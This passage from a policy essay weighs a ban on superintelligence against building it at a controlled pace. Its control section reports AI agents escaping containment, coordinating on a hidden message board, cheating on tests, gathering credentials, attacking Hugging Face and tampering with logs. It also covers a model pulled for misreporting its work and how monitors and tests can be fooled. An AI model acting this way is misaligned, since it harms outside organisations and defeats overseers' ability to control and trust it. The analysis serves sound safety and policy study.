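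The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatories but no more legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but as NDTV Profit reported that month in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

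Amodei welcomed the accord. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argues that one company abandoning its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public. That is his main reason for wanting a law, and it applies equally to Anthropic's 14 days.

### Objections

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". A 90-day wait would still allow four rounds a year, which supports his view. So does the intrusion that Anthropic took about seven months to discover, since a 90-day wait would have ended long before then. Amodei can answer that an agency could extend the wait, and that the fifth principle would let it stop a model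 outright. Both answers depend on the agency being willing to use its powers and knowing when to use them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time is bound to fail and companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is the most serious objection to the second and fifth principles, which rely on such judgements. It is less serious for the waiting period, because an agency can measure whether a model is much more capable than the last one without predicting what it will do. Approval will mean very little unless the tests improve, though Amodei would presumably answer that the extra time will produce better ones.

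Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of Part 2 but does not believe Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of the things Amodei now recommends. He means Anthropic's own draft, which it showed to congressional offices and which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws.

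Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, that some of the ideas about pacing were too new to have been written as legislation, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. Anthropic has also backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though these mainly require companies to disclose information. Bullock had at first been less critical of the draft. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and acknowledging that Anthropic might have weakened the shutdown power for fear that a president would abuse it.

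Bullock's objection is a reason to distrust Anthropic, but not to think the five principles are wrong. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which is a fair way to settle the objection. Amodei says passing such a law will be one of his top priorities, but Part 2 names no bill or sponsor.

Other critics fear that the rules would do too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, told his followers that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new competitors can. Limiting the rules to frontier companies would spare most small firms, but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic.

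### How pacing differs from a conditional ban

Amodei's plan and the Statement on Superintelligence both make further development depend on safety. They differ most when the evidence is unclear.

| What the evidence shows | Controlled pace | Conditional prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would be safe | Development continues, with waits | The ban ends if the public also agrees |
| A particular model is dangerous | An agency can block it until its safeguards improve | The ban on superintelligence stays |
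| Nobody can tell | Development continues unless the law makes companies prove safety | The ban on superintelligence stays |

A conditional prohibition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build, while Amodei's second principle puts it mostly on the authorities, who have to find an unacceptable risk before they can block a model. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can reliably judge these risks, the authorities will often have no grounds to act. The same inability to judge the risks would keep a conditional prohibition in place indefinitely, a drawback that Amodei's approach avoids.

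The consequences of failing a test also differ. A company that failed under Amodei's rules could temporarily lose one model, but it could improve the safeguards and try again while its rivals carried on. Under a ban, if one company's safety work failed, that would be evidence against letting anyone proceed.

The fifth principle could bring the two positions much closer together. It lets the authorities halt a model that has reached a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, so its effect depends largely on where they set that level and what they count as adequate. If they set the level just below superintelligence and required proof that people could control the system, no company could go further without that proof. This would amount to a conditional prohibition, though without the Statement's requirement of public support.

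## The case against withholding it

Some opponents of a ban expect superintelligence soon and want its benefits as early as possible. Others think the concept of superintelligence is confused. Opponents make four main arguments: that delay costs lives, that enforcing a ban would require dangerous powers, that there is nothing coherent to ban, and that restraint would sacrifice innovation.

### Delay costs lives

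About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence might save most of them, so refusing to build it is also dangerous. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. He rejects critics' comparison of building it to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe.

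His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, which he gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73 and rounding. If superintelligence cured ageing, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

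(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below 97.1%.

This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If people had 80 years left without superintelligence, instead of 40, the cut-off would only fall to 94.3%. But if superintelligence improved medicine without curing ageing, and raised life expectancy from 40 more years to 60, the cut-off would fall to 33.3%. Even then, a 10% risk of extinction would be worth taking for anything more than about four and a half extra years of life. Few people think about their lives this way, and Bostrom himself notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

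People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20%, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk is still about 19%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of the people now alive would die during that year, and a launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2% of the people now alive.

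The death rate in this model is too high for the near future. Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by 40 years, which implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual number is about 60 million, because most people are not yet old. The same reasoning gives very different answers with other yearly losses:

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from 20% |
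|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at the model's death rate | 2.5% | About 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | About 7% | 10 years |
| Humanity's whole future, if other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year | 0.1% | About 1% | 28 years |

The best answer for people now alive is somewhere between the first two rows, since their death rate will rise as they age.

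Counting future generations favours a much longer wait, because humanity would probably survive for a long time without AI. Bostrom leaves them out of this paper, but he argued in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people would accept a higher one. However, governments rarely give much weight to people who may be born thousands of years from now.

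Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a later government can end a delay that has gone on too long, although too late for the people who died in the meantime. Bostrom replies that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, which would deny people the benefits of superintelligence. That is possible, but a later generation could still repeal the ban.

He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system. He would therefore agree with Amodei about slowing down at the end, but not necessarily about slowing down now. He also says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

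Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for haste "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead* and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Someone has to enforce a ban. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that governments could create a powerful control apparatus to enforce it, which could push the world towards totalitarianism.

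This danger would grow as AI methods improved. At the rate of improvement that Aguirre cites for image recognition, a system that now takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train would take about 10<sup>23</sup> after ten years. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could perform that many operations in under two weeks. Inspectors who had started by watching a few dozen giant data centres would then have to watch every university and medium-sized company, and eventually perhaps home computers.

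Governments might also exempt themselves. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exception for national security would move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and a coup is easier to prepare. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. If nobody could, a conditional ban would never end unless it let someone build a system to test. The builder would probably be a government project with a monopoly.

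Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, also fear concentrated power. According to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they think keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals recover quickly from cyberattacks, whoever carries them out. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that governments can do this without extraordinary powers, though they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Resilience is a good answer to criminals who misuse AI, but a much weaker one to a system that can outthink the defenders.

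*AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. It also argues that no government would consider regulating misalignment, but Sanders and Casar's bill has since brought that idea to Congress.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the world already controls nuclear material without becoming a police state. Under a treaty in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count their uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras in their nuclear plants, and hardly anyone outside the industry notices. The inspectors can concentrate on relatively few buildings because a bomb needs rare material that is hard to make. A ban on superintelligence could be just as unobtrusive as long as developers need tens of thousands of specialised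 chips.

But the comparison also helps the critics. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The nuclear treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers, so it concentrated power as well as limiting it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall much each year, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI may keep falling. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a ban of five or ten years, but it gets stronger the longer a ban lasts. Governments could slow the fall in computation by banning research into better methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, but then they would have to monitor what scientists study and publish.

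Power might become even more concentrated without a ban. If one company or government had the only superintelligence, it could become far more powerful than any inspectorate.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects to Miotti's proposed treaty on the grounds that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. But many countries have banned human cloning, although nobody is known to have cloned a person. The objection is more serious if superintelligence is so distant or so vaguely defined that any rule written today would fail to cover it.

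Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, expects machines to surpass people eventually but thinks language models are the wrong way to get there. He argues that a system trained mainly on text understands less about the physical world than a young child does. He has also argued that such a system's mistakes compound. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

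The second argument is weaker than it used to be. In METR's tests, agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Agents can run tests, notice that a repair has failed and try something else, so one mistake need not ruin the rest of the task. But METR's tasks take place on a computer, so the results are little evidence of whether LeCun is right about the physical world. Even if he is, his objection is to the route being taken to superintelligence, and someone may find a better one.

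Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained under human control. They offer "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. According to Velikov, they consider superintelligence an incoherent concept because it confuses ability with power. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or machines can do very little. On this view, people can stay in control by limiting what an AI system can access, auditing it and building in fail-safes.

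Narayanan and Kapoor have not softened their position. In *At a glance*, they list their recent essays, including one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and one from August on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. For the August essay, their team gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

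Two cases are not many, but they show a gap between writing code and doing good research. The gap may be closing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how its staff went from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files. It reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic has an interest in impressing people, and code is only part of research, but this is rapid progress on work that AI would need to do to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have stronger evidence for "can't yet" than for "won't".

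The attack on Hugging Face is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, so limiting what a system is allowed to do did not fully limit its power. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the containment was poor and that OpenAI still managed to shut the agents down. But an AI agent, unlike electricity in an insulated cable, might look for a gap in its containment.

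Their doubt about sudden leaps has better support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines what happens when each generation of AI builds the next one faster. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit within two years, so in theory AI could improve without limit in that time. The paper finds that such growth is impossible unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. It couldn't happen if training a new model always took at least a month. Progress could still be faster than exponential, though, which might leave governments very little time to respond.

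If superintelligence is far away, as sceptics believe, any preparation made now will be badly aimed, according to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship. That is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules for a machine nobody understands, but a weaker reason not to require permission before anyone builds one, since officials could decide later what to ask of applicants. The review also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves room for laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

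Some people who are sceptical of superintelligence still distrust the companies pursuing it. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wants somebody to intervene against the leading AI companies because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them incapable of acting reasonably. He wants to change how this small group of companies does AI research, not to stop the research altogether.

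### Innovation and public benefit

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long opposed restraints on AI. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation told AI developers, "Accelerate, Don't Pause." In 2026 ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, responded to Sanders and Casar's bill in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness*. He argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that a ban would sacrifice these benefits because of predictions about what AI might become. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also says China would not stop.

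In 2023, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole made a similar argument in *Stop the AI Pause*, a blog post published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They wrote that the world most needed a pause in "dystopian AI thinking". They thought existing laws and informal rules could manage many of the risks, and that people could develop new tools for the rest. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union had secretly continued to develop biological weapons after signing a treaty against them, and concluded that good actors need AI to block bad ones. But the United States did not resume its own biological weapons programme in response, and it is possible to defend against a weapon without building the same one.

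The Trump administration shares this concern for prosperity and also wants America to win. An executive order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump has since ruled out mandatory licensing for new models, though he accepts some precautions if they are voluntary, as his accord with the AI companies shows.

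Supporters of a ban reply that it would preserve most of these benefits. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to build controllable AI tools for health, energy and education instead. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new American data centres, which it calls "unilateral disarmament", and proposes prohibiting only superintelligence. The strength of this reply depends on the bill. Sanders and Casar's would pause all advanced AI and might outlaw models that people already use, so Castro is right that people could lose a great deal. His objection is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone.

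Castro also writes that AI's benefits "are already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", but he is comparing the benefits of current AI with the risks of future AI. A ban limited to superintelligence would give up only the benefits of superintelligence, which are as speculative as its dangers. In December 2025 ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* called current systems "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", a description that became harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face seven months later.

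### Near or far

Bostrom's argument and the sceptics' argument cannot both succeed. Bostrom needs superintelligence to be powerful enough to defeat ageing, and close enough for people alive today to benefit. If it is 50 years away, fewer than three in ten of those people will live to see it, at the death rate in his model. His argument also fails if the concept of superintelligence makes no sense. But if he is right about how much superintelligence could do, it is not a normal technology, and the sceptics are wrong to assure people that they have time to adapt.

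Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence is near could still use both arguments, saying that people should build it for the benefits if it is near, and that a ban is pointless if it is far away or impossible. But a pointless ban also does little harm if it is narrow and easy to enforce, because it stops people from doing something they couldn't have done anyway. The decision therefore depends mostly on what people should do if superintelligence is near, and in that case the sceptics can no longer reassure anyone about the danger.

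Narayanan and Kapoor would object to deciding the matter by probabilities, since they argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, nobody can show that the risk is below Bostrom's 97.1% or above the 10% that many supporters of a ban fear. Their objection weakens both calculations, but it leaves open who should have to prove their case before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

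*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026 by Ball's own institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted that each leading AI company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. The institute therefore does not rely on superintelligence being distant. Someone who expects this growth and still opposes a ban has to believe either that people can control such a workforce or that trying to stop it would be worse.

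## Whether autonomous systems can be kept under control

People control an AI system as long as they can correct, stop or replace it. Each of the four answers depends on a claim about whether people could still do this if the system were far more capable than they are.

| Answer | What has to be true about control |
|---|---|
| Prohibit it | Nobody can yet show that people would keep control of superintelligence, and they might be unable to reverse a failure |
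| Build only tools | People can control very capable AI that only advises them, but not AI that acts on its own |
| Build at a controlled pace | Control is achievable, research on today's models carries over to stronger ones, and serious faults appear while people can still fix them |
| Build without special restraint | Developers will solve the problem in the ordinary course of business, or society will be able to recover from their failures |

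The argument for prohibition requires only the weakest claim about control, which is that we don't know whether it would work. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that control would fail, but a supporter of a ban doesn't have to. Bostrom can tolerate a large chance of failure because he expects so much from success. The argument for pacing depends most on evidence that control works.

### The attack on Hugging Face

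In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, then looked for the test answers on other companies' computers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

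OpenAI gives its own explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce cheating that developers never asked for.

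It is weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Most of the agents seem to have been aiming for a good score. But some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Theorists have long predicted that systems with very different goals would seek resources in this way, an idea called instrumental convergence.

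Some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. Another recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on after treating a message from a fellow agent as permission, though that agent had no authority to give it. People who expect training to give models some regard for others can point to the agents that left, but the one that carried on shows how little it may take to overcome that regard.

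OpenAI had not applied its normal safeguards to the test. It later found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. It also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These estimates suggest that existing methods could have prevented this attack. However, OpenAI made both estimates itself, and it had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring.

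According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Its security monitors raised the alarm on 19 July, ten days after an agent first broke into an outside company's platform and three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI then stopped the agents. People could have stopped them at any time, but for ten days nobody knew they needed to.

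Misbehavior by more capable agents may be harder to notice. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs while looking for ways to get their cheating accepted. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake. Monitoring depends on logs and transcripts. Another investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

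### Incidents elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the incidents went back to April. A model that mistakes a real company for a practice target and attacks it may be following its instructions. Such a mistake is better evidence of careless testing than of bad goals, though the damage to the company is the same.

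Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give a rough idea of how often frontier models misbehave. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. The models included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* (2026). The institute chose its tests to look for dangerous behaviour, so the 8% figure can't be applied to ordinary office tasks. But even a low rate matters when companies use agents on a large scale. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.08%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would still have about eight incidents daily.

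OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find gaps, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It monitors all internal uses where a model has access to tools. Even so, on 20 September another research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

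OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be fast enough for an attack like the one in July, which lasted for days, but someone or something still has to give the order. Researchers are supposed to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants the shutdown to be automatic eventually.

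### What passing a test can show

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September because of its own test results. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

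OpenAI's cancelled release is the best recent evidence for pacing, because the company found a fault before release and held the model back. Supporters of unrestrained development can also cite it, because customers don't want software that lies to them, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Withholding a dangerous model that customers loved would be a harder test of a developer's restraint. The case also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than an older one, so developers can't rely on alignment to improve by itself.

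*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's employees began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added more monitoring and restored limited access. Flying became safe through the same kind of trial and error, which works as long as people survive each failure and can recognise it.

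A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's researchers are studying this gap between tests and real use, according to the list of publications in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*. The value of a test depends on how likely a bad model is to pass it. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. An honest model would pass their test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to

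0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 2.2%

But if a deceptive model could recognise the test and pass it 95% of the time, the chance that the model was deceptive would fall only to 9.6%, so the developers would have learned almost nothing. A superintelligent system would presumably be very good at recognising tests, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about its goals unless researchers could also examine its reasoning or internal workings.

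This is why OpenAI puts so much weight on monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, the most capable systems, which most need checking, will be the hardest to check. This is a more worrying sign for superintelligence than any single break-in because it is a trend, though better methods could still reverse it.

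Developers also rate the risks of their own models in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and in separate risk reports. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged the risk that sabotage by the model would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. The company did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Claude, which was relevant evidence, but the break-in was far from a catastrophe and the rating may still have been right. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity. That rating is about how much damage the model could do, and even a model that obeys its developer perfectly can be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

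The most hopeful evidence for control may be that AI can help with safety research. In August 2026 automated researchers, AI agents that run experiments themselves, mitigated ten alignment failures that people had chosen for them. If this works more widely, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI, as pacing requires. But people already knew about these ten failures and could tell whether a remedy had helped. A superintelligent system might have faults that nobody has thought of. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, question any plan to have AI solve AI safety unless the people in charge also come to understand the solution, since they would otherwise be relying on one system they don't understand to judge whether another is safe.

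This evidence concerns systems that people can still switch off, and it does not settle whether people could control superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reduced safeguards and persistent faults that developers may learn to correct. A model in 2026 may behave well partly because it could not get away with misbehaving.

### What experts expect

For their 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. One randomly assigned group estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 19%.

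The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording, so neither 5% nor 10% should be treated as a measurement. The spread of answers is more informative. Many researchers gave figures close to zero, while a minority gave very high ones, which pulled the means far above the medians.

People with good forecasting records are less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including AI specialists and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would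 improve at mathematics. This is a reason to doubt their judgement of AI progress, but a weaker reason to think they underestimated the risk of extinction.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, although people who have studied them disagree too. The sample was small, and all three surveys took place before the incidents of 2026.

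Prominent individuals are just as divided. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving AI, but he strongly believes that a good outcome is possible. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming. Averaging these views would not produce a scientific consensus, because it would hide the disagreement rather than resolve it.

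### Safety cases

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. Polling scientists is one way to look for that consensus, but a poll doesn't show whether they have good reasons for their views. Safety cases are better. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case is a structured argument, so critics can attack a particular step or piece of evidence.

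Suppose a company wants to show that a training run won't harm anyone outside its laboratory. It might argue that there is a 10% chance that the model will try to break out, a 5% chance that an attempt gets past containment, and a 10% chance that monitors miss it. If each figure takes the earlier failures into account, the overall risk is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05%

or one in 2,000. The catch is that one cause can defeat several safeguards. A model clever enough to escape containment is probably better than average at fooling monitors. If monitors missed half of such models, the risk would be five times as high. In July 2026 all three protections failed together, since the agents tried to get out, the containment had flaws, and OpenAI was not running the monitors on that test.

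*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the main arguments a developer can use to show that a system is safe. The developer of a weak system can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer of a more dangerous one has to show that its safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its capabilities to do harm. Nobody could honestly argue that a superintelligence was unable to cause a catastrophe, so the easiest and best-tested kind of safety case would be unavailable for the systems covered by a ban.

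OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026, a day after the press reported that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in a test, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines do not cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to the public.

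According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Their responsibility for safety would count in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

These are sensible rules for a company, but they wouldn't produce a scientific consensus by themselves. All the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if the safeguards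 stopped it. That change matters because any attempt is evidence about the model's goals, while its success depends partly on how good the safeguards are.

Outside scientists would have to be able to check the company's argument. After the Hugging Face attack, METR said that independent investigators looking for the causes of such behaviour would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. For the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR's six days at OpenAI fell far short of this. A consensus among scientists who had seen only what a company chose to show them would be weak evidence that its argument was sound.

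The scientists would also have to agree on what counts as good evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and attributes this to the speed of technical change. By the time researchers agree on how to test one kind of system, developers may have moved on to another, so a slower pace of development would help.

Even a well-documented safety case may not show that anyone understands the system. Engineers once had to understand a system to write its safety case, but Barrett and colleagues warn that people now work under time pressure and can have AI write documents that only sound coherent. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have tried their method on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and on an imaginary robotics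 company, but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. They add that if people cannot understand a highly advanced system, that may be worth knowing in itself. It would also give a regulator good reason to refuse permission.

OpenAI said in a statement on 30 November that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The system might do what people wanted, but they could no longer check whether it did. OpenAI would therefore limit superintelligence and require developers to show sufficient safeguards each time they cross a new threshold of ability.

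It suggests setting those thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and a better predictor would have a lower score. In general, for a text of *N* words,

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.)

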